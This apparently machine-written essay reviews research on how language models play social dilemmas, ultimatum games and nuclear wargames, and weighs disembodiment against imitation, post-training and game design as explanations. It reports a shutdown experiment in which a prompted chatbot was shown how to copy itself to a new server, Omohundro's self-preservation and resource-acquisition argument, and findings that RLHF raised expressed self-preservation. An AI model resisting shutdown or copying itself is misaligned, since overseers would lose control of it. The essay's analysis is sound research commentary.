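# Does Language-Model Play in Games Reveal Bodiless Agents or Imitated Human Text?

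## The question and the rival explanations

Language models are programs trained to predict text. Given a description of a game and a list of permitted moves, a language model can play by continuing the text with a move. Researchers have had language models play games that economists, psychologists and military planners devised for people, from splitting sums of money to simulated wars. Many of these games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. In the best known, the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (act for the joint good) or defect (take the private advantage). Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators.

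Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, has reported two results that are hard to reconcile. In tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros in 2025, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when hostile opponents exploited them. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and found that the taboo on nuclear weapons did not prevent nuclear escalation.

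The lack of a body could explain either result. A player might cooperate because it never goes hungry and so has nothing to fight over, or launch an attack because it cannot die and so has nothing to fear. Because the same premise leads to opposite behavior, there is reason to be wary of both explanations. The missing body may also have little to do with how the models play. They learned from text written by people with bodies, developers then trained them to give answers that users like, and the experimenters supplied the goal.

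### How a language model becomes a player

In the first stage of building these systems, called pretraining, developers train a neural network on a very large body of mostly human-written text. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it better predicts each next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write the result as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. To generate text, software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

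Suppose a story breaks off at "so this time I will", just after a partner has cheated the narrator. The model assigns high probability to whatever people tend to write at such a point. If people tend to write about getting even, the model's move is to defect, and this doesn't require anyone to feel cheated.

*Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) describes next-token prediction as "arguably" a form of imitative learning, though an odd one. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, trained on more than 200 billion tokens, while an average twelve-year-old has encountered roughly 100 million. The child also learns in a social and physical setting, which the model lacks.

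A base model has had only pretraining. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate well. In the typical procedure Hillier and colleagues describe, developers first fine-tune the model on demonstrations of good answers. They then collect comparisons between pairs of outputs and use them to train a separate reward model that scores new outputs. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. The players in Payne's nuclear crises were all commercial models that had been through some kind of post-training. The experimenter's prompt usually also adds a persona, a character or identity for the model to adopt, such as the president of a nuclear-armed state.

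### What a missing body might change

Language models run on physical computers, so "disembodied" needs a narrower meaning, which Shanahan (2025) gives in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*. A human or a mouse perceives and acts through one spatially confined body, in continuous time, in a lasting world that it shares with others of its kind, whereas a language model does not. An operator can suspend the model's computation between two tokens for a second or a year without changing the output, but a mouse running from a cat cannot stop halfway. Turn-based games suit such a player fairly well because it does not get tired or hungry while its opponent deliberates.

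The disembodiment explanation is that a model plays as it does because it has no body, and so no hunger, pain, fear or death of its own. People who start from this premise, or a similar one, have made opposite predictions.

The clearest statement of the peaceful prediction is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and point out that this ability does not supply the goal. In animals, natural selection supplied it by hardwiring survival into even simple nervous systems. LeCun and Zador argue that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct that could lead to an urge to dominate. They add that dominance-seeking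 seems to follow testosterone more closely than intelligence, and that some clever animals don't live in clear hierarchies. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups.

The argument depends on whether a system evolved, so it implies that a robot with a steel body would have no more survival instinct than a chatbot. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper that discusses the argument, adds that evolved aliens might threaten us where our own machines would not. LeCun and Zador thought people would almost certainly turn AI into weapons under human command, so a model that launches missiles after a prompt has told it to win is not a counterexample to their view. The problem with their view is that it assumes an artificial system gets its goals from its designers. A language model gets much of its behaviour from text written by people, whom natural selection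 did shape, and it could acquire a survival instinct from that text.

The opposite prediction is that a player without a body lacks what holds people back. Payne argued in *I, Warbot* (Hurst, 2021) that machines reason about war differently from us. In a later summary, he wrote that they lack the "embodied, emotional substrate" of human strategic judgment, "for better and for worse". He therefore predicts a difference but not its direction. A machine without emotions lacks both the fear that restrains people and the anger that makes them less restrained. An earlier book of his, which NDU Press (2019) reviewed, traced human strategy to evolved psychology and to emotions that often make decisions less rational.

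A philosophical basis for the worry comes from the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart, who was writing about people and law. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, asks the reader to imagine that humans had impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, and drew their food from the air. Rules against violence, and the minimum rules of property that let food grow until someone eats it, would then lose the necessity they have for us. Hart (1961), in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, turns this into what he calls the minimum content of natural law. Given that people want to survive, five plain facts about them explain why every workable society has rules protecting persons, property and promises:

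- their bodies are vulnerable;
- they are roughly equal in strength, and even the strongest must sleep;
- their altruism is limited;
- food and shelter are scarce;
- their understanding and strength of will are limited.

On this argument, a machine that needs no food has one less reason to fight, but if nobody can hurt it, it also has one less reason to accept restraint. Hart thought that people immensely stronger than the rest "might have much to gain by aggression". He also says that a system of mutual restraint would be impossible among devils who would destroy others regardless of the harm to themselves. Nuclear deterrence has the same weakness, since it works only on someone who minds being destroyed. But applying Hart's point about crabs to a language model is an extrapolation. His argument concerns the reasons a being would have for accepting rules, not what a text predictor will do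 when it plays a head of state whose citizens can all die in the story.

Computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an argument for self-preservation that does not depend on having a body. Omohundro (2008) argues that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its builders took great care. As he later summarized the reasoning, a robot that is switched off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends the argument to resources. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it acquires the subgoal of getting more of both. The same reasoning applies to goals other than chess.

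This argument is a direct reply to LeCun and Zador, since it derives self-protection from the goal, without an instinct. But it assumes an agent that holds a goal steadily and works out how to achieve it, and how far a language model in a game is such an agent is part of the dispute. The argument also explains little about one-round games, where the player has no later use for anything it hoards.

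The lack of a body alone cannot explain any difference in how Claude and Gemini play the same game, because all language models of this kind equally lack bodies. It could explain only the ways the models as a group differ from people, and those might also come from the large amount of training text the models have in common.

### Imitation, post-training and the design of the game

The imitation explanation is that a model plays as it does because it reproduces patterns in text written by embodied people. Shanahan and colleagues note that the training text is full of characters who say "I", most of them human, "with vulnerable bodies and finite lives". When a prompt sets up a human-like dialogue, the most likely continuation comes from a character of that kind, with a survival instinct. *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the *Terminator* films and *Ex Machina* all feature a machine that attacks people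 to save itself, and a suitable prompt can lead the model to play that role too. LeCun and Zador cited HAL and Skynet as myths that mislead the public, while Shanahan and colleagues treat the same myths as training data that can affect what a machine does.

Shanahan and colleagues also warn against treating any one character as the model's real self. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, has it reveal the object, and then regenerates that last answer. The chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier replies equally well, because it never settled on one. Similarly, a ruthless move in a single run may show one of many characters that the prompt allowed. The analogy is weaker for systems that write out their reasoning before they move, and Shanahan and colleagues concede that an agent could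 commit itself by recording the object in a hidden monologue.

Role play also helps make sense of what a machine would be preserving in self-preservation, which is otherwise puzzling. A person's death is a fairly unambiguous state of the body, but a chatbot playing a threatened character might try to save its servers, the process that serves all current users, the single running conversation, or a stored copy of that conversation for later. Shanahan considered similar candidates two years later and concluded that none of them is a convincing site for an enduring self. If a model in a survival game defends "itself", the prompt or the training text has probably determined what "itself" refers to.

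Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, and they said it was unclear how far the role-play account still applies after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model's play may instead come from what developers rewarded after pretraining. This post-training explanation is the natural one for friendly play, because human raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, and a model that has learned to be agreeable may well stay agreeable in a prisoner's dilemma. But in experiments by Ethan Perez and others that Shanahan and colleagues cite, some forms of RLHF also made models more inclined to express a desire for self-preservation.

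The game-setup explanation puts the cause in the goals, role descriptions, deadlines and menu of moves that the experimenter supplied. It matters in a recent dispute about an experiment in which a chatbot faced shutdown. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural-network research, took the experiment as a sign that such systems "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports that the chatbot had been instructed to advance renewable energy at all costs, because nothing else mattered. A company email then explained that the firm was shutting the chatbot down because it no longer wanted that goal, and described how the chatbot might copy itself to a new server. When the magazine asked Hinton whether Claude, Anthropic's model, has a survival instinct, he answered much as Omohundro would, by describing what an intelligent agent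 with subgoals will realize. That may be right in general, but in this experiment the prompt contained the goal, the threat and the means of escape, and the chatbot needed no survival instinct to connect them.

The design of the game could also explain how models play wargames. Wargames typically offer the model an escalation ladder, a list of moves in a crisis that the designer chooses and orders from concession to all-out war. Time limits matter too. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and three quarters of those with one. Lacking a body can't explain that difference, because the model had no body in either condition.

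| Explanation | Where the play comes from | What one should then find |
|---|---|---|
| Disembodiment | No hunger, pain, fear or death of the model's own | Models depart from human play in a shared direction, whatever their text, training or prompt |
| Imitation | Patterns in text by embodied people | Play resembles what people write about such situations, and shifts when the training text does |
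| Post-training | What developers rewarded after pretraining | A base model and the assistant built on it play differently |
| Game setup | The experimenter's goals, roles, deadlines and menu | The same model plays differently when one of these changes |

### Which evidence could separate them

More than one of these explanations can be true. Pretraining may teach a model to imitate both vengeful and forgiving characters, post-training may make the forgiving ones more likely, and a deadline in the prompt may make the vengeful ones more likely again. The lack of a body could also matter, if a person in the same position would have felt dread and held back.

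The disembodiment explanation is hard to test because text by embodied people carries traces of bodily motives. People write about hunger, panic and revenge, and about what they did next. A system that has no body and feels nothing can therefore make a fearful or vengeful move simply because such moves follow such situations in human writing. So a human-looking move is no evidence of human-like needs, and an inhuman-looking one is only weak evidence of bodilessness, since novels and strategy manuals contain plenty of cold-blooded launches.

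Two kinds of test work better. One examines behaviour that depends on a bodily state in humans. Suppose people bargain more impatiently when they have missed a meal. If a model also bargains more impatiently when the prompt says its character has missed a meal, the pattern must have come from text or training, because the model has no stomach to produce it. If the model's behaviour does not change, its lack of a body is a possible explanation, but only a weak one, because people may seldom write about that effect.

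An experiment can test one suspected cause by changing it and holding the rest fixed. For example, it can compare models trained on different text in the same game with the same prompt, the same base model with and without RLHF, or the same finished model with and without a deadline. Nobody can test the lack of a body this way, because they would have to give the same model hunger and mortality without changing anything else. The case for disembodiment therefore has to rest on whatever the other causes don't explain.

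A small calculation shows how much the choice of test matters. All its numbers are invented. Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, is

posterior odds = prior odds × P(observation | imitation) ÷ P(observation | disembodiment).

The last two terms make up the likelihood ratio. Suppose the two explanations are defined so that only one can be true, and the odds between them start even. A model then launches a nuclear strike in a wargame. Suppose the launch has a probability of 0.7 under imitation, because crisis fiction is full of launches, and also 0.7 under disembodiment, because the model has no body to be harmed. The ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 1, so the odds stay even. A larger tournament with a thousand more launches of the same kind wouldn't change the odds, because each launch would also have a ratio of 1.

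Now suppose experimenters retrain the model on different text and play the same game again. If imitation is right, the play should change, with probability 0.8, say. If disembodiment is right, the new text should make little difference, since the model is as bodiless as before, but retraining might disturb something else, so the probability of a change is, say, 0.1. If the play does change, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, and even odds become 8 to 1, or about 89% for imitation. Someone who started at 4 to 1 in favour of disembodiment would end at 2 to 1 in favour of imitation. If the play stays the same, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.9, about 0.22, and the probability of imitation falls from 50% to about 18%.

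## Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a good first case because simple arithmetic shows what a self-interested player should do, and economists have long recorded what people do instead. Language models have played many versions of the game. They often cooperate more than people do, but how much depends heavily on the model, the wording and the opponent.

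### When cooperation pays

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used the standard payoffs. In each cell the row player's points come first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice, because the other player can respond to earlier moves. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, it beat far more elaborate programs.

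Suppose the match ends with probability p after each round, so it lasts 1/p rounds on average. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates expects 3/p points. A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + (1 − p)/p. Cooperation earns more when p is below 1/2. A player who alternates, starting with defection, earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Over each pair of rounds, this beats always cooperating if 5 > 3 + 3(1 − p), which holds when p is above 1/3. So cooperating is the best reply to tit-for-tat when p is below 1/3.

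Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. Against tit-for-tat, at 10%, always cooperating earns an average of 30 points and always defecting earns 14 (ignoring a cap of 30 rounds). At 75%, cooperating earns 4 points and defecting about 5.3.

If both players know which round is the last, the argument for cooperating fails in every round. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the final round, so neither can secure future cooperation by cooperating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. People often cooperate in such games anyway.

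Tit-for-tat has a weakness, which a short match between two tit-for-tat players shows. Player B defects by mistake in round 3.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | C | C | C | D | C | D |
| Player B | C | C | D (slip) | C | D | C |

The two players take turns defecting for the rest of the match. If A instead forgives the defection by cooperating in round 4, both go back to cooperating. After six rounds, A has 15 points, one fewer than it would have with strict tit-for-tat, but after ten rounds it is ahead, with 27 against 26. One common measure of forgiveness is how often a player cooperates immediately after an opponent has exploited it.

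### Results from the earlier models

Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They submitted the work in 2023 and published it in 2025, so it is now mostly of historical interest. They labeled the moves with neutral letters and told the models there would be ten rounds. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 0.

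One opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine. This looks like a grudge, but it also raised GPT-4's score. Because the opponent never retaliated, the nine defections earned 90 points, while cooperating in those rounds would have earned 72. However, GPT-4 never defected against an opponent that always cooperated, although doing so would have raised its score just as much. Its play therefore looks more like grim trigger, a classic strategy that cooperates until the opponent first defects and then defects in every later round.

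Akata and colleagues changed the labels, the units, the cover story and the length of the game, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving. It began to cooperate again when they told it that the other player can make mistakes, an idea they took from an experiment in which the same information made people more forgiving. People accept "it was a mistake" as an excuse, and a model trained on their writing could learn to do the same. But a purely calculating player would also have some reason to try cooperating again after learning this, so the match with human behaviour is only modest evidence for imitation.

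Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play games of 100 rounds and repeated each game 100 times. The opponents moved at random, with a probability of cooperating that the researchers varied from 0 to 1. The researchers also asked the models about the payoffs and the history of the game, to check that the models' moves did not come from confusion. The models answered most questions with 80% to 100% accuracy.

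None of the three models tended to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people had in earlier experiments, and they rarely retaliated when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated, which Fontana and colleagues considered closer to human play. A random opponent does not respond to the other player's moves, so each act of cooperation toward it loses points. The goal given in the prompt was the highest possible score in the long run, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at the expense of that goal.

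Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament against 240 established strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models did about as well as the best of the classic strategies and shared their main traits. They opened by cooperating, retaliated against defection and sometimes left a defection unpunished.

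The study is less useful for comparing models with people. Only ten people took part, and the paper is inconsistent about whether models or people adapt faster when an opponent switches strategy. According to the introduction, the models adapt more slowly, but the results table shows them adapting faster, in 3.7 rounds compared with 5.4 for people.

### The tournaments of 2025

Payne and Alloui-Cros built their tournaments to resemble natural selection. Most started with 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and strategies that scored above average gained copies in the next phase. The models' prompt included the payoffs, the chance that the match would end, and the match history, with instructions to maximize total score and write a rationale before each move. Seven tournaments produced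 nearly 32,000 moves with rationales.

The table shows results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. "Forgives" is the share of times the model cooperated immediately after the opponent exploited it.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini cooperates | OpenAI cooperates | Gemini forgives | OpenAI forgives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
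| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 10%, mostly against other language models | 92.5% | 95.7% | 9.1% | 47.3% |

Gemini and OpenAI's model behaved similarly in long matches and almost oppositely in short ones. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, the payoffs favoured defection, and Gemini defected. OpenAI's model cooperated more than ever and was eliminated by the third phase, while Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, played only in the last tournament. It cooperated 95.8% of the time and forgave 62.6% of the time, more than either rival, and finished ahead of OpenAI's model and just behind Gemini.

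Each tournament ran only once, so luck could have affected which strategies died out. With a 75% chance of ending after each round, the average match lasted 1.3 rounds, so the cooperation rates there mostly reflect opening moves, and the forgiveness figure for OpenAI is based on about six cases. The models were also small and cheap. OpenAI's were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, and a larger OpenAI model might play differently.

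### Work from 2026

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups rather than pairs, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. In one of their games, each player either keeps a point or contributes it. Contributions double, and the whole group shares them equally. A contributor therefore gets back half a point from their own contribution in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

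Each model wrote strategies in plain language and then turned them into code. The prompt told it to be either collective or selfish, or used a synonym. When the researchers ran the strategies against every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a short four-player game, Claude's collective strategies cooperated 68% of the time and its selfish ones 8%. GPT's cooperated 67% and 9% of the time, and Gemini's 39% and 14%. For Claude and GPT, then, the instruction made a difference of about 60 percentage points, twice the largest gap between companies under the same instruction. This is strong evidence for the game-setup explanation.

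Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. In groups of four, the users' total earnings settled at 65% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and the figure fell to 4%. The study included no older models, so it cannot show whether newer ones are more selfish.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tried nine open-weight models (which anyone can download) in a grid of 625 players and chose Llama 4 for further tests because its average cooperation rate was closest to the human one. As in the human data, cooperation fell early and then levelled off.

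The individual players looked much less human than the group did. On the grid, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The copies of Llama 4 averaged 29.1%, with a standard deviation of only 7 points. The copies also responded differently from people to their neighbours' last moves. Decision rules that differ from people's can therefore produce a group curve that looks human, which weakens any argument from average cooperation rates for either explanation.

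Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models, most of them already old, with human data from games of 100 rounds. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma and Falcon stayed above 87%. Microsoft's Phi reversed the human pattern, cooperating 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing ones. The evidence is weak because Gao and Raffo ran no significance tests and their prompt told each model that it was a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies.

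### Why the models differ

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash received identical prompts, but in the shortest matches one nearly always cooperated while the other nearly always defected. Disembodiment can't account for that gap, or for the one between Llama 2 and Llama 3, which come from the same company. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation differs across both companies and model generations.

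Post-training may explain the kindness, since it rewards agreeable answers. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) found a possible example by accident in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They asked models to write strategies for a dilemma described as a story. In one story, academic researchers could share their findings or hide them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy. When the team changed the setting to commercial engineering, the refusals stopped. The dilemma was the same, so the refusals probably came from what post-training had taught the model about acceptable conduct.

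The network experiment also hints that post-training affects how models play. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues included versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had altered to remove some effects of safety training, and these played differently from the originals. But post-training does not always make a model cooperative. Google post-trains Gemini, which still defected in almost every short match. Perhaps Google gave more weight to correct calculation, though the tournaments can't show this. Experiments that retrain a model on the dilemma itself test the effect of training more directly.

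### The same payoffs in different words

Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels (2024), in *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments*, kept the payoffs fixed and changed the description of the game. Copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played each other for ten rounds. Each player got 20 points for mutual cooperation and 8 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector got 28 and the cooperator got 0. A neutral description said that the player was "together with another participant", another said that the two had a joint enemy, and a third said that they were competing. The prompts deliberately did not tell the models to maximize their score.

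| Description | GPT-3.5 cooperates | GPT-4 cooperates | People cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.0% | 99.5% | 74.3% |
| Joint enemy | 86.0% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| Competition | 76.6% | 41.2% | 57.3% |

GPT-4's cooperation falls by 58 points when the word "competing" appears. Having learned how people write about competition would give the model a reason to cooperate less, but lacking a body would not. The wording is technically part of the game's setup, but changing it leaves every incentive the same, so it can only affect cooperation through what the model has learned to associate with the words. This suggests that GPT-4 is imitating human text, although the experiment can't separate what it learned in pretraining from what it learned later.

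However, the models did not simply copy people. Mentioning a joint enemy had almost no effect on people's cooperation but cut GPT-4's by 24 points, perhaps because "enemy" appears mostly in writing about fighting. The human figures come from an earlier single-round experiment, and Engel and colleagues warn that this limits the comparison.

The model cooperated less with real people than with a copy of itself, and the description mattered less. In the neutral version, about 41% of the people defected in the first round, and the model retaliated. Those people averaged 102 points, compared with 169 for people who cooperated in that round.

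### Recall or reasoning

Few games have a larger literature than the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a model's training text may have included the claim that tit-for-tat wins. Singh and colleagues named the game in their prompt. Akata's team used letters for the moves, and Gao and Raffo used colours, but such changes may not do much to keep a model from recognising the game. In 2025, Willis and colleagues avoided the language of game theory and described the dilemma as, for example, a diplomatic negotiation over trade. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still wrote strategies that seemed to come from game theory. With the ordinary prompt, strategies written under a neutral instruction broadly followed tit-for-tat and cooperated with each other about 99% of the time.

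Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that recall can't explain their results. They note that the literature has no record of matches between these particular models, and they varied the chance of ending and added random players so that no remembered strategy would always win. They also cite the models' rationales. In one match with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini wrote that it expected four rounds, though the correct figure is 1.33. It then cooperated, which would have made sense with four rounds to come. This suggests that the calculation affected the move.

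But the same rationale also named tit-for-tat and mentioned its record of success. Gemini seems to have recalled a strategy and then used a mistaken calculation to decide whether it applied. Even the rule that short matches favour defection is standard textbook material, so Gemini's switch at 75% could be a remembered rule applied to a new number. OpenAI's model sometimes mentioned the 75% but still cooperated to build trust, so mentioning the number did not guarantee that a model used it.

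The imitation explanation covers writing about how people behave, including their anger and their second chances, as well as writing about how a rational player ought to behave, such as textbooks. A model that follows the textbooks will look colder or more consistent than people in a laboratory, but it will still be imitating something that people wrote.

### What the models might share

Defenders of the disembodiment explanation can reasonably reply that the lack of a body could shift every model away from human play in the same direction, and that each company's training could add a further shift of its own. The differences between Gemini and GPT would then not measure the shared shift.

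The models were not all kinder than people. Llama 3 was often uncooperative, Phi cooperated half as often as people with a fixed partner, and Llama 4 cooperated less than people in three of the four network conditions. The lack of a body could explain any extra kindness, because a player without needs might lose nothing by being generous. In the experiment by Engel and colleagues, people played for money, which buys food and shelter, while the models played for points they could not use. But post-training could explain the kindness equally well, even if all the models shared it. Researchers could test the effect of money by having people play for worthless points. If those people played like the models, the missing stake would explain the kindness without any appeal to a missing body.

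The narrow spread among individual players is another candidate. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found it in both of the models they checked, and varying the randomness of the sampling did not remove it. But the spread may be narrow simply because the 625 players on the grid were copies of one network. 625 copies of one person would presumably also play more alike than 625 strangers. The researchers also cite evidence that post-training narrows the range of a model's answers.

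Payne and Alloui-Cros found that Gemini's rationales discussed the opponent's thinking less often after a defection (70.2% of cases) than after cooperation (78.5%). For OpenAI's model, the figures were 84.6% and 87.1%. Payne and Alloui-Cros had expected a defection to make a player think harder about the opponent, as betrayal probably would in a person. If people do react to betrayal by paying closer attention, both models would differ from them in a way that fits a player with no sense of alarm. But the OpenAI difference is based on 149 defections and is smaller than its standard error of about 3 points, so only Gemini shows a clear drop. Two other language models coded the rationales, and they disagreed about what counted as modelling an opponent. The study also had no human players who wrote down their reasons before each move, so the comparison with people is still a guess.

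## Dividing money with a human or with another machine

Evidence from the repeated prisoner's dilemma consists mostly of counts of moves. In studies where people refuse an unfair share of money, researchers have also measured brain activity and skin responses during the decision. Refusal is therefore a good candidate for a test based on behaviour that depends on a bodily state in humans.

### Two ways to split 100 units

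In the dictator game, one player divides 100 units and the other must accept what is left. A dictator who cares only about money keeps all 100. In the ultimatum game, the first player, called the proposer, offers a share of the 100 units, and the second, called the responder, can refuse it. If the proposer offers 20 and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 80. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, so the responder gives up 20 units to deny the proposer 80.

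Game theorists solve the ultimatum game by starting from the last move. A responder who cares only about money would accept 1 unit out of 100 rather than get nothing, so a proposer who expects this offers 1 and keeps 99. People don't play this way. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which human proposers give away slightly more than 40% on average, and most often half. *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey and colleagues, 2003) reports that responders refuse offers of around 20% about half the time.

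At that refusal rate, a proposer who offers 20 keeps 80 half the time, for an average of 40, while one who offers 50 almost always keeps 50. A proposer may therefore make a fair offer out of kindness or just to earn more. The responder's refusal is harder to explain as self-interest, because in a single anonymous round it costs money and earns nothing later.

### Why people refuse

Sanfey and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people as they responded to splits of $10, some supposedly from human partners and some from a computer. Everyone accepted the even splits. People refused offers of $1 and $2 more often when they thought a human had made them. Unfair offers from humans also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region that is active in pain, hunger, thirst and disgust. People with stronger insula responses refused more of these offers, with a correlation of about 0.45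 on the right side. But this correlation comes from a small sample and doesn't show that anything outside the brain affects the decision.

In *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity*, Dunn, Evans and colleagues (2012) measured skin conductance, which rises with bodily arousal, in 51 people who were splitting £10. The response was larger for offers that people went on to refuse than for offers they accepted. A larger difference went with more refusals only among people who could count their own heartbeats accurately, which suggests that arousal was not just a by-product of the decision. However, people who counted poorly refused just as many offers, and Dunn and colleagues say their findings do not imply that refusal requires a bodily response.

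Stronger evidence against anger as the cause comes from the impunity game, in which a responder can refuse their own share but the proposer still keeps theirs. Refusing 20 out of 100 turns an 80–20 split into 80–0, so it doesn't punish the proposer. If anger simply overrides self-interest, people should refuse about as often in this game as in the ultimatum game. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023), Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues had the same people respond in both games to real offers from proposers who did not know which game they were in. Responders refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game, although they reported more anger in the impunity game. Activity in their frowning muscles did not predict refusal.

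*Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*, an imaging study of 15 people, found the opposite. Participants refused about 45% of unfair offers even though refusing could not make the split fair, and their right anterior insula was active when they refused. The study by Buskens and colleagues deserves more weight because it had at least 70 responders.

The link between the body and refusal is therefore weaker than the 2003 scans suggested. People may refuse an offer because they want to punish the proposer or make the outcome more equal, and a player without a body could share or copy either aim. So if a model refuses less often than people do, its lack of a body is only one possible reason.

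### Six models as responders and proposers

Douglas Araujo, of Brazil's central bank, and Harald Uhlig, of the University of Chicago, had six models play both roles. As responder, a model named the lowest share it would accept. All the models except GPT-5 mini were open and small enough to run on a laptop, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. The stakes ranged from $10 to $10,000. The prompt either made the model a player ("You have $10") or had it advise one ("I have $10"), and described the opponent as a person or another AI. No one played the opponent, and no money changed hands. Araujo and Uhlig ran each combination 50 times without assigning a persona.

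| Model | Average share offered | Average lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled (32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig expected two patterns. In "Spock" mode, named after the logical *Star Trek* character, a model keeps as much as it can as proposer and accepts almost anything as responder. In "Human" mode, it makes fair offers and refuses low ones. They also found an "Altruistic" mode, in which the proposer gives away well over half. The same model could switch modes when the prompt changed.

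Mistral and the smaller Llama demanded large shares. Neither has an insula or skin, so a player evidently doesn't need a body to turn down money for the sake of fairness. But this doesn't show that either model feels anger, since the models could be imitating the many people in human writing who reject insulting deals.

GPT-5 mini accepted almost any offer, and this is ambiguous too. It might have no anger to overcome, or it might be following the textbook solution, which is also human text. As proposer, it wrote in one rationale that a rational responder should accept any amount above zero, so offering 1% gives the highest return.

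How each model's answers varied is more informative. The smaller Llama demanded at least half in every condition except when it played for itself against another AI, where it accepted far less. That was the only condition in which the prompt left people out, which fits the role-play account.

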